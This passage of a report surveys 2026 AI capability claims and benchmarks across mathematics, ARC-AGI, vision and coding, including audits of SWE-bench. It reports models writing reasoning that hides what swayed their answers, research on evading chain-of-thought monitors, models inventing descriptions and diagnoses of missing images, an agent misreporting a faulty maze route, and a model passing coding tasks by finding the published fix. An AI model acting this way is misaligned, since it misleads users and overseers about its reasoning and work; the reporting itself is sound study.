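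The 2026 claims are far larger, and most of the important ones come with some formal proof. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on related questions, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies.

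A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code nevertheless contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

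On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems it tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the failures too, since readers need them to judge how often the model succeeds.

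About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest, and there are far more manuscripts than specialists can referee quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

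One of the best-known results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. It had not passed verification by late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as doubting that anyone understands the proof. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes another result as a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claimed only that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8.

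Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. As recently as August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that Claude could make progress only on a related problem. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the day after its release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that they ran several independent checkers on it and confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland also ran the check on his own computer. The proof is the best verified of the major results, and it implies that OpenAI's weaker claim is true, although OpenAI's argument could still be wrong.

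Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize, and James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

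A valid proof can also fall short of what a company claims for it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and presented it as part of a Millennium problem. The physicists it had asked to handle the proof later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement expressly excludes this kind of existence proof unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory.

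A model cannot have memorized a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, so these results rule out the crudest version of the claim that models only repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence of originality. In an earlier result on the soficity problem, a question about infinite groups, Astra's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American credits the model with great patience in assembling existing pieces rather than with a profound leap. Much human mathematics also combines existing ideas. The soficity result is consistent with the training experiments in which models learned to combine familiar skills more easily than to find new strategies. Mathematicians will not be able to judge whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea until they understand it.

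### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test learning with as little help from prior knowledge as possible. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In a simple example, a green square moves from the top left to the bottom left in one pair, and a blue square moves from the centre to the bottom of its column in another. The rule seems to be that squares fall. If the new grid has two squares in one column, the solver also has to infer that the upper one lands on the lower one, which neither pair showed.

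Ordinary language models did badly on these tasks for years. GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved about 5% of them. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that December, and 87.5% with about 170 times the compute. By 2026 the best models solved nearly all of this first version. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, came out in March 2025. Models initially scored below 5% on it, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026.

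ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with games without instructions. The player sees a grid and a few controls and must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A solver can no longer study all the evidence before answering, because it has to decide which actions will produce useful evidence. The score therefore depends on how many actions a model needs as well as whether it finishes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a human baseline from tests with about 500 members of the public, in which people could solve every game.

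No frontier model reached 1% at launch. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, and ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% for it the same day.

The two scores come from different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can write notes for its next turn, but the harness discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. A person in the same position would forget every deliberation once she had moved and would have only her notebook to go on. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the older parts of the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

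| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. Even at the "none" setting, Astra scored 34 percentage points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Astra could evidently work out the rules, and its lower score in the Standard harness mostly reflects the difficulty of keeping track of what it had learned. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

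The dispute over harnesses had begun with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test withheld features the model normally uses. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions without provider-specific settings make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Both positions are reasonable. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the 99.9% is a better guide to what customers using OpenAI's software would get. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, mixes the two kinds of score and greatly exaggerates the improvement, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Other models may also gain from a better harness. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for running agents, claims 99.95% for Claude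 Opus 5 with its own harness, but this result is unverified.

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. But with the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which moves to make next. This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from limited experience. However, the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

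### Broad expert knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam tests how much specialist knowledge a model can use. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025. It contains 2,500 questions from experts in more than a hundred subjects, all with short answers that are easy to grade. The tasks include translating an ancient inscription and identifying a detail of bird anatomy. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch, about 3% for GPT-4o and less than 10% for o1.

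Scores rose steadily from there. According to the companies' own reports, GPT-5 reached about 25% in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro 37.5% that November and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.4% in February 2026, all without tools. Access to web search and other tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 40% to about 53%, which suggests that many of the questions depend on finding an obscure fact. The answer key is also unreliable in places. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers reviewed these subjects and put the figure at about 18%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model had matched the exam's mistakes.

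### The case that the models do not reason

The most widely discussed criticism came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues avoided mathematics benchmarks because of contamination and used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

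Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens to spare. Their accuracy still fell to zero when they were given the solution method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model's training data contained few examples of the larger river puzzles.

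Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which names Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, but the test counted these as failures by the models. He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured willingness to write out very long lists. The models sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves to save space, and when he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they produced a correct one. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors.

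His objections are valid, but much of the result still holds. If each move takes ten tokens, 15 disks require about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Claude could use. But ten disks require only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. They also failed on river puzzles with three pairs, which do have a solution.

A small, constant error rate explains more of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will complete the 255 moves for 8 disks in 77% of attempts, the 1,023 moves for 10 disks in 36%, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks in under 2%. Accuracy falls abruptly even though the model's method and skill haven't changed. Later experiments support this account. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each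 one. They completed more than a million moves without a mistake, but the researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested execution and not planning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Apple test, with mixed results. Models were allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so they didn't have to give one enormous answer, but they still struggled at around eight disks. When the researchers used only river puzzles that have a solution, the models easily solved some with more than 100 pairs. The original river results are therefore weak evidence of a general limit on reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi results do show a weakness in carrying out long procedures exactly.

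Other tests make small changes to familiar problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned school mathematics questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version, but accuracy varied noticeably and usually fell when the numbers changed. The paper also added details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In a question about counting kiwis, for example, some models subtracted the five that were smaller than average. Such details lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 percentage points and affected weaker models much more. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) made small changes to hard competition problems so that the usual solution method no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, often because it applied the usual method anyway.

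These studies established that a good benchmark score can rest partly on recognising a type of question. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages don't describe current ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a related test, because a player who applies a familiar method without checking it against the new game will waste actions. Astra, a 2026 model, wasted few. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether a model ignores a misleading sentence in a familiar question, so it isn't a direct repeat of the earlier studies. Failures on altered questions also don't show that a model never reasons. People who can reason make careless mistakes too when a question resembles one they know, and o1-preview still answered most of the altered questions correctly.

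### Whether the written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

A model's written steps may not be what determined its answer, even when they are sound. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had evidently influenced its choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Otherwise, they usually wrote an argument for the suggested answer as if they had worked it out from the question.

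The models could answer these questions without writing out any steps, so what they wrote could differ from the process that produced the answer. It can differ less when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025, Google DeepMind) found that models have difficulty hiding their reasoning on tasks they can't do without it. A long calculation in which each line depends on the one before is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a short explanation of an easy choice.

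## Reading images, charts and screens

Reasoning models write out their reasoning in text, but many questions come with a chart, a photographed page or a screenshot. Software must first convert the picture into the form the model uses for words. Models have improved quickly at answering expert questions about pictures and finding items on a screen, but they still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy.

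### How an image enters the model

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To add an image, most systems cut it into small squares called patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels holds 768 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A neural network called the image encoder compares the patches with one another. It then turns each patch, or small group of patches, into a vector that also encodes its position in the image. The language model processes these vectors in the same sequence as the words of the prompt.

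Images often lose fine detail before they reach the encoder. Suppose an encoder accepts at most 1,280 by 720 pixels and divides them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Software must then shrink a screenshot from a 3,840 by 2,160 monitor to a third of its width and height. An icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide, half the width of a patch, and letters 12 pixels high shrink to 4 pixels, too small to read reliably.

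Exact positions and counts can also get lost. The model receives the position of each patch, but it receives an object's position within the patch only if the encoder preserved it in the vector. The sequence also has no separate entry for each object. One coin may cover a dozen patches, or two touching coins may share one, so the model has to infer the number of coins from very similar vectors.

Many early systems connected a trained image encoder to a trained language model. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, used a small network to convert vectors from CLIP, an OpenAI encoder, into ones its language model could use. This took little additional training, but CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and captions rarely mention details such as which way a dog is facing or how many windows a house has. The language model can't recover details that the encoder has discarded. In 2024, researchers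 built a test called MMVP from pairs of images that look clearly different to people but have nearly the same CLIP vectors, and leading models often confused them.

Other developers train on images and text together from the start, as Google said it did with its first Gemini models in 2023. Such a model may still contain an encoder, but training can adjust the whole network to reduce errors in predicting text, so the parts that process images can learn to keep details that matter for answers. Developers publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to measure how much joint training helps.

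Even then, the system usually encodes the image only once. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that this need not prevent careful inspection, since a model can shift its attention between patches as it reasons. Whether models do this well enough has to be tested.

### Reasoning with images

OpenAI introduced a partial remedy for lost detail with o3 in April 2025. During its chain of thought, o3 can use tools to crop, enlarge or rotate the picture, then reason from the altered version. In the screenshot example, cropping to the ninth of the screen around the icon would let the encoder process that area at full size, making the icon 24 pixels wide again. o3 can also run Python code to measure features such as the height of a bar in a chart.

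In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploaded a photo of a notebook and asked what was written on it. The model enlarged the photo, found that the writing was upside down and rotated the photo. It then cropped the relevant part and rotated that too. After 20 seconds it answered, "4th February – finish roadmap."

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reported that this approach scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. It also reported that the models sometimes made long series of unnecessary crops and could misread a picture even after cropping the right part. Repeated attempts at the same problem could follow different approaches, some of which led to wrong answers. *InSight-o3* (2025) introduced a test of gathering details scattered across complex reports and maps, and described open models as still weak at this kind of reasoning compared with proprietary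 ones.

### Scores on exams, charts, screens and video

MMMU is the best-known exam with pictures, with about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects. Its images include circuit diagrams, paintings and medical scans. The strongest of the final-year students who took it in their own subjects scored 88.6%. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. A harder version, MMMU-Pro, removes questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten options instead of four. Tabbit's *Qwen official release notes and complete performance results* gives Alibaba's own figure for Qwen3.8-Max on this version, 82.3%.

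CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Some questions are about labels and values visible on the chart, while others require reasoning, such as comparing trends in several panels. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, people answered 80.5% of the reasoning questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 47.1%. By July 2026, Zhang, Tao and colleagues described both CharXiv and MMMU-Pro as close to saturation.

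ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find an item on a screen. Given a screenshot of professional software, such as a video editor, and a short instruction, the model must give the point to click. The answer is correct if the point lies inside the right button or field. In figures OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, Claude Fable 5 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. Operating a computer from screenshots also requires deciding what to click and noticing when a step has failed, which this test doesn't measure.

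Astra improved even more at reading sheet music, where a note's height on the staff determines its pitch. On a collection of string quartets, OpenAI measured how much editing a model's transcription would need to match the correct notation. Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19, where 1 is a perfect transcription. The result comes from OpenAI's own testing, but it suggests that Astra has become much better at preserving exact positions, at least in printed music.

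Models usually process a video as a series of still frames taken at intervals, so they can miss anything that happens between frames. Video-MME asks multiple-choice questions about 900 videos that last from a few seconds to an hour. Tabbit lists 90.4% for Qwen3.8-Max, again from Alibaba, but the model had the subtitles, which may be enough to answer a question about an interview or a lecture.

These benchmarks mostly use clear material and questions with a single answer. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, tests models on real-world commercial images in five kinds of task. Even Astra, which ranked second of 63 models in October 2026, scored only 83.4%.

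### Answering without the image

A high score on a picture-based exam doesn't prove that a model used the pictures. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions on one such exam, MMMU, without seeing any images. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, extended the check to four newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro and Video-MME, and did not tell the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original scores. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top.

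Those percentages include lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions with the image would score 25% by guessing at random without it, or 31% of its original score. The percentages are still far higher than luck can explain, and the text of the questions can account for the rest in several ways. A description of a patient's symptoms may point to the diagnosis without the scan. Wrong options may be implausible, or the answers may follow a pattern. Mentioning a benchmark's name also raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they were trained on some of its material.

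To test how well a model can score using such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays. On questions held back from its training, it beat every frontier model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* used a similar method, training a text-only model on part of a benchmark and testing it on the rest. This raised the model's score by 17.9 percentage points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, but by very little on MMMU. MMMU therefore seems to have few answer patterns that a model can exploit, and models that do well on it without the images probably rely on subject knowledge.

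Text cues explain a large part of the scores on exams like these, but a model that can answer without a picture may still use one when it's provided. Text cues can't explain the progress on ScreenSpot-Pro or sheet music, because an instruction to open a menu doesn't include the menu's location. Models have improved at reading images, but the college exams are a poor measure of how much.

Asadi and colleagues asked models about images in 20 categories without attaching the images, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, it often reported serious conditions such as melanoma. A patient whose upload had failed could receive such a diagnosis with no sign that the model had never received the image.

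### Tasks that people find easy

In 2024, *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, tested models on questions such as whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross and which letter in a word is circled. Four leading models averaged below 60% accuracy. A year later, OpenAI reported a record score for o3 on the same test, but models have since failed in similar ways on harder tests of basic perception.

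ClockBench tests whether models can read analogue clocks, using 180 clocks with four questions about each. The model has to read the time or recognise that it is impossible, add or subtract an interval, rotate a hand, and convert the time to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when the benchmark launched, five people averaged 89.1% and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%. The median human error was three minutes, while the best model's was an hour. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that GPT-5.4 later scored 50.6% at high reasoning effort, still 39.5 percentage points below people.

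More reasoning in text does not necessarily help a model read an image. In an earlier edition of ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of GPT-5 meant for quick conversation scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% without extended reasoning and 14.4% with it. If a model misjudges the angle of a clock hand at the start, it will still get the wrong time after a long chain of correct arithmetic.

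Part of the problem may be a lack of practice. According to *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), most of the training collections whose contents are public had no examples of clock reading. An experiment from November 2026 supports this explanation. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) describes a system that draws clocks showing a requested time. To evaluate it, its developers had two frontier models and a small specialised program read the clocks, and counted how often both hands were within six degrees of the requested position:

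| Reader | Times on the quarter-hour | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Specialised clock reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |

Some of the drawings were wrong, so even a perfect reader would have scored below 100%. The specialised program did equally well on both sets, which suggests that the two sets were about equally accurate, but the frontier models did 16 to 21 points worse on the less common times. They had to answer within 512 or 1,024 tokens, so they might do somewhat better with tools and more tokens for reasoning.

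BabyVision covers a wider range of basic abilities. Chen, Xie and colleagues drew on children's textbooks and developmental tests to write 388 questions of 22 types, including following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting blocks in a pile. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20% behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. On counting blocks, the best model scored 20.5%, while people made no mistakes. *KidVis* (2026), which tests six basic visual abilities, also found large deficits on tasks that children do instinctively.

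Scores on BabyVision have since risen. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page lists 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That is still about 26 points below the adult score. LLM Stats collects results from other sources, so the conditions may differ from those in January.

The largest gap appears in ActiveVision, which Zhang, Tao and colleagues released in July 2026. Its tasks require looking at an image repeatedly, for example to count the closed loops in a tangle of ropes or find every piece of cloth with the same outline as a template. A program generates the layout at random, and an image model redraws it as a realistic photograph. A short verbal description can't capture all the information needed to answer. GPT-5.5 scored only 2.4% without the images, so the text gives little help.

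Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions, taking about 34 seconds each. The researchers tested models first without tools and then as agents that could write and run their own image-processing code:

| Model | Without tools | With code | Minutes per question with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 |

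There are so few questions that the differences between models without tools mean little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum multiplied its cost nearly a hundredfold and improved its score by only eight points. The models undercounted objects, and did so by more as scenes became more crowded. When they had to follow a path, they usually lost it within one or two steps. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later. Astra is good at finding buttons, but that doesn't show it can trace a rope through a tangle.

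Code helped most where a program could crop and measure shapes. It helped much less with following paths, where GPT-5.5 solved 1 of 25 questions and Fable 5 solved 10. Realistic shadows and textures often led the programs to produce errors, which the agents failed to notice. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing, concluded that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted it.

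## Writing and maintaining software

Errors in ordinary software are easier to find than the ones the agents in ActiveVision missed, because a developer can run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. AI companies use such tests to train coding models, the models run tests while they work, and most benchmarks use them to score the result. Between 2021 and 2026, the largest piece of code that models could write to pass such tests grew from a single function to a whole program. Code that passes its tests can still be too poor to keep, and researchers only recently began to measure how often that happens.

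### From one function to one issue

HumanEval, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems. The model receives the name of a function and a brief description of what it should do, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It writes the function, and a program runs several tests on it. OpenAI's first Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct (pass@100). By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 90% with a single attempt, which left the benchmark little room to show further improvement.

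Programmers usually work in a repository, which holds all of a project's files and the record of past changes. Someone reports a fault or requests a feature in a note called an issue. A developer then has to find the relevant code, often among thousands of files, and change it without breaking anything else. SWE-bench, a benchmark that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton released in October 2023, contains 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had already resolved every issue, so each came with a real solution and tests.

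Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model tested when SWE-bench was released, solved 1.96% of its issues. A search program picked out some files, and Claude 2 had to write the whole change at once without running anything. In 2024 the Princeton group behind SWE-bench built SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model open files, edit them and run programs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the issues with the search program and 12.5% with SWE-agent. Much of the early progress therefore came from better harnesses.

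### How an agent fixes an issue, and how SWE-bench scores the result

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks that Django's login function stop querying the database when the username is missing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the accepted solution, which adds two lines. A coding agent might reach it as follows:

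1. The agent searches the repository for the function's name and opens the file that contains it.
2. It writes a short script that tries to log in without a username and counts the database queries. The script reports one query, which confirms the fault.
3. It edits the function to stop immediately if the username or password is missing.
4. It runs the script again and gets no queries, but one of the project's existing tests now fails. On sites where people log in with an email address, the function receives the address under a different name and copies it into the username one line later.
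5. It moves the new check below that line, runs the tests again and submits its changes, which programmers call a patch.

Epoch AI explains that the model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, which is what a maintainer would see. It doesn't receive the tests that decide its score. SWE-bench applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. In the Django example, one of them could count the queries during a login without a username. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

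The original developers wrote these tests to check their own solution. A correct solution can fail them because it works differently, and a careless one can pass if its errors are in places the developers didn't think to test.

### Near saturation, and the audits

OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified that August. AI companies adopted it as the standard measure of coding ability, and forecasters used it too. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier.

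OpenAI then investigated whether the models or the remaining tasks were responsible for the slowdown. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue didn't describe. The developers of one mathematics library had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests check all three, although the model receives a description of only one.

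The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's estimated error rate of 5–10%. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to that limit.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add about six points to its score. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's chain of thought shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other companies' models about the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one solution word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another solution from little more than the task's ID. Every model tested had evidently seen some of the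 material in training, though OpenAI did not estimate how many tasks this affected. OpenAI had a commercial interest in retiring a benchmark that Anthropic's models had usually led, but it also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes harder tasks from a wider range of software, including business applications. Its public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage AI companies from training on the code. The best models scored about 23% at launch and 80.3% eight months later. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for these tasks before a researcher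 made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined in detail | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks found to be faulty | about 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

An individual audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the entire set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but consistent with it, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too weak, which are solvable but can let an incomplete solution pass.

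If 27–34% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 66–73%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Models must have passed some of the faulty tasks through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original solution. They could also look up the solution. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports an investigation by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix on the web or in the repository's history. When Cursor blocked both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Even without looking up the fix, the model could apparently pass about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had done so.

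Faulty tasks lower scores and leaks raise them, and nobody has recalculated the old results with both removed. These problems matter most for comparisons between leading models, where a difference of three or four points on either benchmark now means very little. But they can't account for the whole rise since 2023. Faulty tasks make up about a sixth of SWE-bench Verified, while the best score rose from 2% on the original SWE-bench to 81% on the verified set.

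Results on private code support this. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* tested agents on 65 changes made by the data company's engineers. Nearly all were in a private repository with 17 million lines of code, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Snowflake confirmed that each task's original solution passed its hidden tests. Its own harness, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. Agents passed 80% of attempts when the change was in Java alone, but only 55% when it involved both Java and C++.

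### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, replaced the automatic tests with human reviewers in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to decide whether they would accept each of 296 patches into the project. Five models, the latest from September 2025, had written the patches. The maintainers were not told whether a patch came from a person or a model.

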